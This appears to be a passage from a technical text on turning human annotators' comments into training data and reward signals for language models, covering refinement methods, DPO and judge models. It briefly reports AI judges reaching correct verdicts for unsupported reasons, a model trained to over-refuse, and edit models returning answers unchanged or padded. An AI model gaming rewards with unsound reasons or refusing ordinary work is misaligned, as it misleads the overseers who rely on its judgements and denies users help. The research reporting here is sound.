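Annotators can also ask a chatbot to write their comments. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), 44 had seen answers that appeared to come from a language model. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

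These figures don't show how many workers use chatbots, but Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions. A 2023 estimate put use at 30% to 40% for tasks that involve writing. The first figure relies on participants admitting that they used a model, and the second is old. Neither covers annotators who work under a company's supervision.

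Comments written by a chatbot are hard to catch because a chatbot can argue equally well for A or B. Even if the annotator chose at random, the chatbot could write a comment that fits the score and correctly points out that B has the wrong day. A reward model trained on such comments would learn the chatbot's preferences, while the developer believed they were the annotator's.

Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style, and 28 had noticed people finishing unusually fast. Only five had used automated detectors, which are unreliable, especially on text written by both a person and a model. A fluent style is also weak evidence of AI use, and rejecting work because of it could deny an honest annotator their pay.

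Prevention is probably more useful. Researchers who took precautions most often warned workers not to use language models, and about a third disabled copying and pasting, but workers can still retype a chatbot's answer or read it aloud into a microphone. Better pay and shorter tasks would reduce the temptation to use a chatbot, while HelpSteer3's 50-word minimum for critiques may increase it. Some researchers would allow AI to correct grammar, which could help people working in a second language, but even light editing can change the meaning. A team that allows it should save the annotator's original comment alongside the edited one.

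### A checking procedure

A team should check a random sample of comments as well as any that look suspicious, and use only the random sample to estimate the overall failure rate. If 6 of 100 randomly chosen comments fail a check, the true failure rate is probably between about 2% and 13%. The table applies five checks to the remark about B.

| Check | In the meeting example | Result that would raise doubts |
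|---|---|---|
| Verify factual claims | Compare the days in B and the notice | B already says Thursday |
| Ask a second person to guess the rating from the comment alone | They read the remark without seeing the score | They guess that B got a 4 |
| Repeat the item | The annotator judges the same summaries two weeks later, in the opposite order | B gets a 2 again, but now for being too long |
| Repeat it with the fault corrected | The annotator judges a version of B that says Thursday | B still gets a 2 |
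| Review conflicts | A reviewer compares the remark, score, choice and any recording | The annotator scored B at 2 but chose it over A |

Before the second person guesses, the team has to remove any words that give the rating away, such as the opening phrases of HelpSteer3 critiques. The team should also ask other people to guess the annotator's choice from the two summaries without the comment, much as Morris and colleagues did with their observers. If people who see only the summaries are right 73% of the time, and people who also see the comment are right 90% of the time, the comment has added information about the annotator's choice.

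In Wu's experiment, guessing the participant's choice from the comment and both answers would have exposed many of the Accepted reasons, because they supported the answer the participant had rejected. But a confabulated reason normally supports the annotator's real choice, so it would pass this check, as a chatbot's comment usually would.

Showing annotators the same items twice helps measure how stable their ratings are. Suppose they make the same choice on 85% of repeated pairs. If each person has a usual preference and departs from it at random, they do so about 8% of the time. When the choice stays the same but the reason changes, the annotator may have had two good reasons or may be inventing new ones, so the reviewer should ask about both reasons.

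The most direct way to test a stated reason is to correct the fault and have the annotator rate the output again. If B's score rises from 2 to 4 when only the day changes, the wrong day probably mattered. But the annotator might remember their complaint and reward the correction, so the team should also change things the annotator did not mention. If shortening B without correcting the day raises the score just as much, length was probably part of the reason.

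When the checks conflict, the reviewer should ask the annotator a neutral question, such as "You gave B a 2 and praised its tone. Is that what you meant?", and save the original comment and score along with any correction. If the annotator is unavailable, the team can still use "it moved to Thursday" to correct B, since the notice confirms it. But the team should not train a reward model to treat the wrong day as the reason for the 2.

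## Turning comments into better answers to learn from

Suppose the remark about B has passed its checks, and B reads, "Hi everyone, just a friendly note that our meeting is on Tuesday. See you there!" The most direct way to use the remark is to make the change it asks for. Someone changes only the day, from Tuesday to Thursday, and the developer trains the policy on the result, summary C.

The annotator could fix this summary in seconds, but fixing a program or a long essay usually takes far more work than saying what is wrong with it. Researchers have therefore had language models do the rewriting.

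### From comment to training example

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this method imitation learning from language feedback. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A person comments on the answer.
3. A rewriting model receives the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several refinements.
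4. A selector scores each refinement by how well it follows the comment.
5. The developers keep the refinement with the highest score.
6. They fine-tune the policy to produce that refinement from the prompt alone.

They can then collect comments on the new policy's answers and start again. The prompt in step 6 contains neither B nor the remark, so the policy learns to write something like C on its first attempt, without an annotator's correction.

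Step 4 stands in for human preference, since nobody asks a person whether the refinement is any good. Scheurer and colleagues asked a language model whether the new text incorporated the feedback, and computed the score from the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies:

R = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, R is 0.75. The team averaged the result over five wordings of the question because a language model's reply can change with the wording.

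### The objective behind the method

The derivation starts with an ideal policy p*, under which better answers are more probable:

p*(y | x) ∝ e^(k · R(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, R is the answer's quality, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The larger k is, the more p* favours the best answers. Training should bring the real policy π close to p*, and the derivation measures the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

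KL(p* ‖ π) = Σ p*(y | x) · ln[ p*(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

The sum is over all possible answers. Training can change only π, so minimizing the divergence is the same as minimizing −Σ p*(y | x) · ln π(y | x). This is ordinary fine-tuning on answers drawn from p*.

Nobody can draw answers from p*, so Scheurer and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a different distribution, q, and weight each one by p*/q to correct for the difference. To produce a draw from q, the policy writes an answer, a person comments on it, and a model rewrites the answer using the comment. Good comments should bring q closer to p*.

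Nobody can calculate q either, so the team assumes that it is the same for every refinement. The weights are then proportional to e^(kR). With k = 10, a refinement that scores 0.9 counts about 7 times as much as one that scores 0.7. With k = 100, it counts almost 500 million times as much. Letting k grow without limit leaves only the top refinement, y*, and the loss becomes

loss = −ln π(y* | x)

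The assumption about q is doubtful, because a rewriting model is much more likely to produce some refinements than others. The derivation also treats the selector's score as a measure of quality, but a refinement can follow the comment perfectly and still be a bad summary. The method therefore needs to be judged by experiment.

### The experiment on summaries

Scheurer and colleagues first tested whether language models could follow comments by asking them to delete up to three particular words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the smaller versions did so at most 8.2% of the time. The team therefore used only the largest models.

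The main experiment covered 5,000 Reddit posts. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 wrote three summaries of each post. One of 31 annotators then chose between two of them, commented on the third, and wrote an ideal summary. The comment had to address the third summary's most important shortcoming. About 77% of comments concerned missing information and 16% accuracy. Collecting the data and evaluating the results cost $40,000.

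The same model then wrote five refinements for each comment. In a separate test of selectors, evaluators preferred the yes-or-no selector's pick to a random refinement 56.0% of the time, with ties counted as half. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65.0%, probably because longer summaries leave out less and most of the comments were about omissions. That rule would fail badly if the comments were about padding. Two reward models trained on the annotators' 5,000 choices scored 63.3% and 61.8%, so a team that has both ratings and comments should consider using the ratings to select refinements.

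Evaluators preferred the selected refinements to the original summaries 69.1% of the time. They preferred random refinements 63.9% of the time, and rewrites made without any comment 59.4% of the time. Asking the model to try again therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over an even split.

Finally, the team fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on different sets of summaries. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each method's summaries to human-written ones.

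| Method | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained to write a comment and then a refinement | 26.1% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements | 36.0% |
| text-davinci-001, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements, with the same reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8% |

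Training on refinements seems to have worked about as well as training on human-written summaries. Scheurer and colleagues say that refinements did better, but the gap in their table is only 0.6 points. An earlier round of judging favoured refinements by 31.3% to 28.9%, with a standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. Even a similar result is surprising, because the human-written summaries were much better than the refinements, and beat the original summaries 83.2% of the time.

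The reward model improved quality more than the refinements did, though it required generating 64 summaries for each one a reader would see. Combining the two gave the best result, but the team did not try the reward model with the GPT-3 model trained on human-written summaries. That combination might have done just as well.

The experiment also weakens the earlier claim that about 100 comments are enough. After training on 100 refinements, GPT-3 won only 19.6% of comparisons, while text-davinci-001 won 22.5% without further training. In the earlier study, the researchers wrote the comments themselves and usually said what the summary should include. Hired annotators wrote more varied comments, which may have been harder to use. This is a reason to ask annotators how to fix an answer as well as what is wrong with it.

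Repeating the cycle had mixed results. After three rounds of 100 comments each, a model trained further in each round did no better than one trained on 300 refinements from the first round, winning 50.9% of comparisons with it. A fresh GPT-3 trained on the refinements from all three rounds won 55.6%. After two rounds, neither approach had helped. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the model trained round by round forgot what it had learned earlier.

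### The experiment on programs

Code makes selection easier, because a developer can run each refinement to see whether it works. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied the same method to beginners' Python programming exercises. They kept only refinements that passed the exercise's unit tests, which check a program's output for known inputs, instead of asking a model whether each refinement followed the comment. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* later presented the two experiments together.

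CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, wrote 30 programs for each of 974 exercises. On 321 exercises, all 30 failed. Annotators chose a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and corrected it with as few changes as possible. For example, one program added up the three smallest numbers in a list instead of the three smallest positive numbers. The annotator wrote that the program should ignore zero and negative numbers, which takes one extra line of code.

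After checks, the team had 195 programs with comments and repairs, at an average of $23 each. It used 44 of them to train a copy of CodeGen-Mono as the rewriter. The model's first attempt at following a comment worked 2% of the time before this training and 19% afterwards. The rewriter then received comments on 128 other exercises and solved 78 of them at least once. Chen and colleagues trained the original model on one working program for each of the 78, and tested it on 100 exercises.

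| Training data | One attempt works | At least one of ten attempts works |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 59% |
| The exercises' official solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Comments and rewrites by InstructGPT, with two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |
| Annotators' own repairs | 33% | 68% |
| The rewriter's repairs, following annotators' comments | 36% | 68% |

The ten-point gain over the untrained model is large for 78 training examples. The three-point lead over the annotators' own repairs is much less certain, because it amounts to about three exercises. Chen and colleagues count 122 comments in total, but this leaves out 50 that never led to a working program, so the method needed 172.

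Both experiments suggest that a model may learn more easily from text that resembles its own writing. CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probabilities to some of the official solutions, and GPT-3 assigned lower probabilities to the human-written summaries than to the refinements. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to prefer human-written refusals made it refuse too often and forget other skills, while training it on refusals it had written under instruction did not. If this explanation is right, one advantage of comments is that they let an annotator correct an answer's content while leaving most of the wording to the model.

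### HelpSteer3's feedback and edit models

In the main method of the two 2023 experiments, a person commented on each answer before a model rewrote it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, trained one model to write the comments and another to make the edits. They already had annotators' critiques, and asked a separate group to edit the answers based on them. The edit model learned from 14,461 of these edited answers, with an average of 2.3 critiques each. The team dropped critiques that the editor's summary of changes did not address, so that the model would not learn to ignore critiques.

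After fine-tuning, the model still ignored some critiques and returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique named an obvious fault. Wang and colleagues think this happened because good edits keep most of the original words. If an editor changes one word out of 15, a model that copies all 15 still predicts 14 correctly.

To fix this, the team trained a reward model to score good edits above both unchanged answers and edits in which annotators had followed their own opinion instead of the critique. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

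The team tested the system on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a language model judges the answers. Adding the feedback and edit models raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 85.0 to 87.0. To test the critiques' effect, the team also trained an edit model without them. Before reinforcement learning, the version with critiques scored 86.4 and the version without scored 84.5, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the version without critiques scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Comments may therefore be worth collecting mainly for hard tasks, where a general instruction to improve the answer is not enough.

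Generating many drafts, critiques and edits and having a reward model choose among the results raised the Arena Hard score to as much as 92.7. People noticed a smaller difference in a test on 50 prompts. Annotators considered 44 pairs valid and found the new answer better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time.

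Wang and colleagues then trained models to answer well without the extra steps, using the system's answers to about 22,000 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model that had written the drafts improved from 85.0 to 88.4. Another model, Llama 3.3, rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was also learning from a stronger model's drafts. Neither gain shows how much the critiques alone helped, because a reward model had selected the answers. Choosing the best of 16 drafts, with no critiques or edits, had already scored 88.5.

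### Newer uses of comments

More capable models still need to be told what is wrong. *RefineBench* (2025) tested 34 models on revising their own answers. Without guidance, most did not improve substantially after five attempts, but feedback on what to fix helped considerably.

Two 2026 papers made rewriting part of reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, a judge scores and comments on a policy's answer, and the policy then writes a second answer with the comment in its prompt. Training uses both answers, so the policy can learn from the improved version and become better at following comments. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, the policy sees several answers, each with its score and critique, and writes a new one that keeps their strengths and avoids their faults. In the meeting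 example, it could take the day from A and the tone from B.

The clearest 2026 evidence that comments can save expert time comes from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), whose method does not depend on rewriting answers. Ye and Benton used experts' comments to keep updating a substitute for the experts' judgement, and trained the policy against it. On creative writing, their best methods recovered 80% of the performance with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of it with 3 times fewer. These results offer little evidence about whether refinements are a good use of the same comments.

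### Pairing the rewrite with the original

Fine-tuning on C gives the policy an example of a good summary, but doesn't teach it that B was worse. A developer can also record the pair as a preference, "C over B", and train a reward model or the policy itself on it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. *RbtAct* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model that writes peer reviews, sets out the loss. For C and B it is

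loss = −ln[ 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ]

d = β · ( ln[ π(C | x) / π₀(C | x) ] − ln[ π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ] )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the starting policy, π₀. At the start of training, d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of C and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.63.

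A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive word. C and B are identical up to the name of the day, so everything before that word cancels out of d, and the few words after it make little difference. DPO therefore trains the policy mainly on the day, whereas fine-tuning on C gives every word equal weight. The policy learns almost nothing about tone from "C over B", because the two summaries have the same tone.

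To teach the model about tone, the developer needs to compare C with A, since both have the right day. C might well win, because the annotator said B had the nicer tone. But the annotator also gave A a 4 and may prefer a notice that takes two seconds to read, so someone should rate C against A before the pair goes into the training data. If C wins, the developer has one pair that isolates accuracy and another that is mainly about warmth, though C is also longer. The original choice of A over B mixed accuracy, warmth and length.

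Even "C over B" is worth spot-checking, because in the experiment on summaries the selected refinements beat the originals only 69.1% of the time. A team that automatically labelled every refinement as the better answer would have put many wrong or meaningless preferences into its data.

DPO can also reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less likely. If the probability of B falls to a hundredth of its starting value while that of C falls by half, the loss is 0.52, which is lower than when C became twice as likely. The policy may have replaced "Tuesday" with "Wednesday", which is also wrong. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the rejected answer's dominant influence on the loss, and proposes a version of DPO that limits that influence. *RbtAct* adds a small multiple of −ln π(preferred answer | x) to the loss, which rewards the policy for making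 the preferred answer more likely.

### How rewriting goes wrong, and how to test for it

A rewriter may ignore the comment it is given. In the experiment on summaries, even the selected rewrites fixed the annotator's main complaint only 57.4% of the time. Rewrites made without the comment fixed it 30.8% of the time, so a good rewrite does not prove that the rewriter used the comment. Chen and colleagues tested this by shuffling the comments, so that the model received remarks about other programs. The share of exercises solved within ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%, which shows that the model was using the comments. A team can run the same test on any rewriter, and should also count how many answers come back unchanged. The code rewriter succeeded less often as the number of bugs in a comment grew, so it may help to split comments that contain several complaints and apply one point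 at a time.

**The rewriter can fix one fault and add another.** It might correct B's day but also invent a room number. The yes-or-no selector could still give this refinement a high score, because the refinement follows the comment. For programs, the team should rerun all the tests, including those the original passed. For text, software can highlight every difference between the two versions, and a person who has not seen the comment can check the changes against the source. That person would catch the room number because the meeting notice does not mention one.

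**The policy applies a local remark too widely.** The comment "Nicer tone" was about a note on a routine meeting. After training on many refinements like C, the policy might open a notice about a colleague's death with "Hi everyone, just a friendly note". Scheurer and colleagues found that training on refinements changed GPT-3's writing even when the prompt contained no Reddit post. By one measure, the change was twice as large as after training on human-written summaries (a divergence of 1.10 against 0.55). The change wasn't necessarily harmful, but it is a reason to test the policy beyond the task the comments were about. The team should write two sets of new prompts, one where the remark applies and one where it doesn't, and compare the policy's answers before and after training. Answers to the first set should improve, while answers to the second should stay much the same. The first set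 should also include meetings that move to other days, in case the policy has only learned to write "Thursday".

**Both models and people sometimes make changes that the critique didn't ask for.** Some of HelpSteer3's editors disagreed with the critiques and made the changes they thought best. When the researchers examined these disagreements, they usually sided with the person who had written the critique. The rejected edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while the accepted ones lengthened them by 33, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. Language models can instead make answers too long. When the team had a general-purpose model critique and edit its own answers, their average length rose from about 2,200 to 3,587 characters.

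A team can check whether the rewriter is adding its own preferences by giving it opposite comments on the same answer. With "keep the friendly tone", the answer should stay warm, and with "too chatty for an office notice", it should become plainer. If both rewrites are longer and more cheerful, the rewriter is adding its own preferences, and a policy trained on the rewrites would learn them as if they were the annotator's.

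## Turning comments into reward scores

Summary C fixes one answer, but the policy will later write notices that no annotator sees. To score those, a developer has to turn remarks like the one about B into something a reward model can learn. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this a challenging inverse problem. The developer sees only the remark and has to infer the preferences behind it.

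The remark about B shows why comments are hard to turn into reward scores. "Wrong day" has no scale, so it could justify deducting half a point or three points. It doesn't mention length, which may mean that the length was fine or that the annotator never thought about it. The complaint concerns one word, while an ordinary reward model scores the whole text. A reward model that learned only to penalize the word "Tuesday" would mark down the next notice even if its meeting was on a Tuesday.

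*Open Problems* (2023) said that methods for inferring rewards from language had not yet been applied to language models. Researchers have since tried several.

| Method | Input | Output for the meeting example | What training minimizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the comment | One comment | Accuracy: bad. Tone: good | Squared error against the labels | The labels depend on who or what assigns them |
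| Write labelled examples | A comment, the answer and its context | B: 0. The same text with "Thursday": 1 | −ln of the probability given to each correct label | A language model can misread the comment |
| Score passages | A comment and the words it refers to | "Tuesday": −1. The greeting: +0.5 | Error on each passage's score | Omissions have no location |
| Train a judge to explain its choice | The prompt and both answers, with a human justification as the target | "B has the wrong day. A is better" | −ln of the probability of each word in the target | The judge can choose correctly for a bad reason |
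| Draw up a rubric | Many comments | Correct day: 70%. Friendly tone: 30% | Error between the weighted total and the rating | Comments rarely supply the weights |

### Labelling the comment

The crudest label is sentiment. A program reads the comment and gives it a number, such as from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive, and the reward model learns to predict that number from the answer. In the remark about B, "wrong" would lower the score and "nicer" would raise it, so the result might be close to zero, even though the annotator gave B only 2 out of 5. The program can also confuse feelings about the subject with a judgment of the answer, for example by scoring "Awful news, but the letter breaks it gently" as negative when it praises the letter.

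Labelling each quality separately keeps more of the remark. If 0 means bad and 1 means good, B gets 0 for accuracy and 1 for tone. If the reward model predicts 0.6 and 0.7, its squared-error loss is 0.6² + 0.3², or 0.45. The developer should leave length out of the loss, because entering a neutral 0.5 would teach the model that B's length was average, though the annotator didn't comment on it.

These labels depend heavily on the labeller. When Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were about correctness, a keyword list found 12.9% and a language model found 61.4%. A fixed list of qualities can also lack the one the annotator had in mind. If someone writes that a notice "sounds like my dentist", the labeller has to force the remark into "tone" or drop it.

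### Writing labelled examples

A language model can also work out which things a comment calls good or bad, and label them. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) tested this in *From Words To Rewards* with 26 people who typed comments to a simple program as it moved across a simulated grid.

The program had to follow a ten-step path that only the participants could see. After each attempt, a participant typed a comment such as "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock". GPT-4o received the comment, the program's route and the positions of landmarks such as the clock. It first classified the comment as a judgment of the route or a suggestion for a new one, since "to the left of the lamp is good" could be either. Then it listed squares and labelled each with a 1 (on the path) or a 0 (off the path).

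The reward model kept two counts for every square, both starting at 0.5. A label of 1 added one to the first count and a label of 0 added one to the second. The square's expected reward was the first count divided by the total:

expected reward = a / (a + b)

A new square therefore starts at 0.5 / 1, or 0.5. One positive label raises it to 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, and a contradictory label brings it back to 0.5. The program then took the route with the highest expected total, and the participant commented again, four times in all.

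When participants had received short instructions on how to comment, the first comment cut the number of wrong steps by 42%, and four comments cut it to about a third. After four comments, the program followed the path perfectly in 25.5% of runs. It never did this when participants compared pairs of routes or when software scored the sentiment of their comments. The first comment helped more than true scores for each square the program had visited, because a person could comment on squares it had not reached yet.

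Without the instructions, comments did about as well as comparisons and produced no perfect runs. People wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although GPT-4o had no information about the path or the star. The instructions were not to mention either, not to refer to earlier attempts, and to describe places by landmarks. A form for this method has to be designed around the information the language model has as well as what the annotator can see. Even with the instructions, only 70.6% of the labels were correct, though comparisons did worse at 63.7%.

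Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also report gains from ten comments in two other simulations. A robot arm's reward rose by 40%, and a program learned to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's cube. Ten comparisons achieved little in either simulation. The 26 participants worked only on the grid, so these results are weaker evidence of how ordinary people would do.

The team leaves training language models to future work. For the meeting example, a language model could label B as 0, C as 1, and a version that says Wednesday as 0. If the reward model gives C a 0.8 probability of being good, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If it gives B a 0.6 probability of being good, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, so B changes the reward model more than C does. But a notice can be more or less friendly in countless ways, unlike a grid square, which is either on the path or off it, and the language model's examples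 may not match what the annotator means by friendly. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest having several models read each comment and keeping only the labels that most of them give.

### Scoring passages

The grid experiment also measured how much it helps to know where a fault is. In simulated runs, the program received either one true score for its whole route or a true score for each square. After four rounds, less than half as many errors remained with square-by-square scores as with a single score.

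The same problem arises when a policy writes text. Suppose the reward model gives B a single low score. Training then makes all 15 words of B less likely, including "friendly". If the annotator has marked "Tuesday" and praised the greeting, the developer can instead give "Tuesday" −1, "Hi everyone, just a friendly note" +0.5, and everything else 0. The policy now has a reason to change the day and keep the greeting. (The separation is not perfect, because reinforcement learning usually passes some of the blame for a bad word back to the words that led to it.)

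*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) gives a language model a reward after each segment of its output, such as a sentence, and trains separate reward models for different faults, such as irrelevance and factual errors. *Text2Grad* (2025) matches each phrase of a written critique to the words it describes and turns the matches into rewards for those words.

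Matching comments to passages, like highlighting on a form, works for "wrong day" but not for omissions or most remarks about tone, so a developer still needs a score for the whole answer. Adding up the rewards for each sentence also favors longer answers. If every correct sentence earns 0.2, five correct sentences earn 1.0 and two earn only 0.4, even if the reader wanted two.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference experiment

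The reward models described so far receive comments only in processed form. A generative reward model, or judge, can learn from the words themselves. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison and then picks one. The more usual scalar reward model outputs only a number. If people's reasons help a model learn how they choose, a judge trained on both the reasons and the choices should choose better than one trained on the choices alone.

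Wang and colleagues tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They already had a dataset in which annotators scored individual answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. For the new dataset, three to five annotators also compared the two answers to each prompt. The annotators had seven options, with no tie allowed: either answer could be slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. They explained each choice in a free-text box, with few rules beyond calling the answers "@Response 1" and "@Response 2".

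The comparisons added information to the scores, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score. But annotators often disagreed about which answer was better and by how much, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of only 0.489. The team filtered out disagreements, as it later did for HelpSteer3, and removed pairs that averaged out to a tie. This raised the kappa to 0.878 and left 6,766 pairs for training.

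The justifications averaged about 100 words. Wang and colleagues split each into a statement of which response was better and an elaboration, and dropped the 7.6% without such a statement. This left 6,287 training pairs with at least one justification that matched the overall choice. Most pairs had several justifications, and the full training set had 23,487.

The judge learned to write the elaboration first and the statement second. Its loss was the sum over all the words in the justification:

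loss = −Σ ln P(next word | prompt, both answers, words so far)

The team trained versions of the judge on different parts of the data and compared them with scalar reward models built from the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. The scores are percentages of correct choices, averaged over four categories.

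| Type of model | What it learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | No further training | 84.0 |
| Judge | One full justification per pair | 86.1 |
| Judge | Up to three full justifications per pair | 88.1 |
| Judge | Statements without elaborations | 88.4 |
| Judge | The choice alone | 90.0 |
| Scalar | The choice, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Scalar | The choice and its strength | 92.7 |
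| Scalar | Helpfulness scores for single answers | 93.0 |
| Scalar | Helpfulness scores, then the choice and its strength | 94.1 |

Training the judge on the annotators' justifications improved it by about four points, but training it on their choices alone improved it by six. The judge's choices got worse as it had to reproduce more of the annotators' reasoning.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can work out for itself why one answer is better, and that this is more effective than following a person's explanation. They think judges did worse than scalar models because a judge has to assess both answers and compare them in one piece of text, while a scalar model handles one answer at a time.

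Another possible reason is that the loss covers every word of the justification, but only a word or two of a 100-word justification indicates which answer won. Most of the training therefore goes into imitating how annotators write, and a judge can reduce its loss considerably without choosing any better. When the target is the choice alone, all of the training goes into choosing. Annotators may also have confabulated some of their justifications, in which case the judge was learning reasons unrelated to the choice.

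The best scalar model had advantages besides omitting the reasons. It learned from the earlier helpfulness scores as well as the choices, and the team pushed its parameters further in the direction that training had already moved them. It also used a loss that gives more weight to strong preferences:

loss = −m · ln P(preferred answer over the other)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the annotator called A "better" than B, the meeting pair's loss would double from 0.31 to 0.63. The closest comparison between the two kinds of model is the judge trained on the choice alone, which scored 90.0, against the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which scored 91.5.

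Training the judge on full justifications instead of the choice alone lowered its average score by 1.9 points, but raised its score from 80.0 to 82.2 in the category with the hardest conversations, where both answers are good. Wang and colleagues consider this category the closest to their training data. On mathematics and code, justifications lowered the score from 90.9 to 84.9, which accounts for 1.5 of the 1.9 points. The lower average may therefore mean only that training on explanations of everyday answers does little to help a judge check a proof.

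Using up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the score on hard conversations from 71.7 to 82.2. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset, another subject or more structured justifications could give a different result.

### Judges since 2025

RewardBench has lost much of its value. Wang and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench's correct math answers are formatted differently from its incorrect ones, so a model can pick the right answer without checking the math. For some of the hard conversations, GPT-4 decided which answer was better. The best models now score above 95%.

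On two newer tests, judges came out ahead. The team trained scalar reward models and judges on the same sets of preferences.

| Training data | RM-Bench: scalar | RM-Bench: judge | JudgeBench: scalar | JudgeBench: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
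| HelpSteer3, all | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

The first row uses the dataset on which the judge lost to the scalar model in 2024. But the new judges started from a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason before answering, after an attempt with the scalar models' 70-billion-parameter starting model failed. They also learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitating text. A judge can now beat a scalar model, but the results don't show that the annotators' reasons helped, because the table doesn't compare the same judge trained with and without them.

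The extra accuracy takes much more computing. A scalar model needs about as much as generating one word, while a judge may write hundreds. Averaging 32 separate judgements raised the best JudgeBench score to 78.6, but it takes 32 times as much computing as a single judgement. Wang and colleagues consider judges impractical for uses such as RLHF, where a reward model has to score huge numbers of answers, but useful for small evaluations. A judge's written comparison can also help a person who has to make the final decision.

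### Rewarding the right reason

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for judge models, the model writes several comparisons of the same pair of answers and gets a reward whenever its final choice matches the annotator's. The model comes up with its own reasons, and with only two possible choices, it will often be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often this happens in their paper *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as the annotators, its critique missed their main points 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

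"Missed" here means that a language model found too little overlap with the human critique, so these figures include critiques that raised a valid point the annotators had overlooked. Still, in a check on 49 examples, comparing a judge's critique with what the annotator had written raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy in deciding whether the judge's critique was sound from 49% to 86%.

The team therefore gave the judge a bonus when its reasons overlapped with the annotator's. The reward was

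R = 1 + λ · S for the right choice, and R = 0 for the wrong one

where S is 1 if the overlap is high enough and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a judge makes three attempts at the meeting pair. One chooses A because B has the wrong day, one chooses A because it is "friendlier", which is false, and one chooses B. With no bonus, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Training compares each with the average of 0.67, so it encourages the true reason and the false one equally, by 0.33. With λ at 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.83. Training now encourages the true reason by 0.67 and the false one by only 0.17.

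A language model measures overlap by extracting the main points of both critiques and calculating an F1 score, which is high only if the judge covers most of the annotator's points and adds few others. For example, if the annotator mentions the day and the tone, and the judge mentions the day and the length, half of each list matches and F1 is 0.5. The judge gets no bonus because the score has to be above 0.5.

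Most preference data has no human critiques, so the team used the pairs that had critiques to train another model to predict the reward, and kept updating that model as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on pairs with critiques worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6 across seven benchmarks when trained without the bonus. The paper reports an average of 64.8 with the bonus, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4, so the improvement is 1.9 points, not 3.2. The judge's writing changed more than its scores did, with words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" appearing more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

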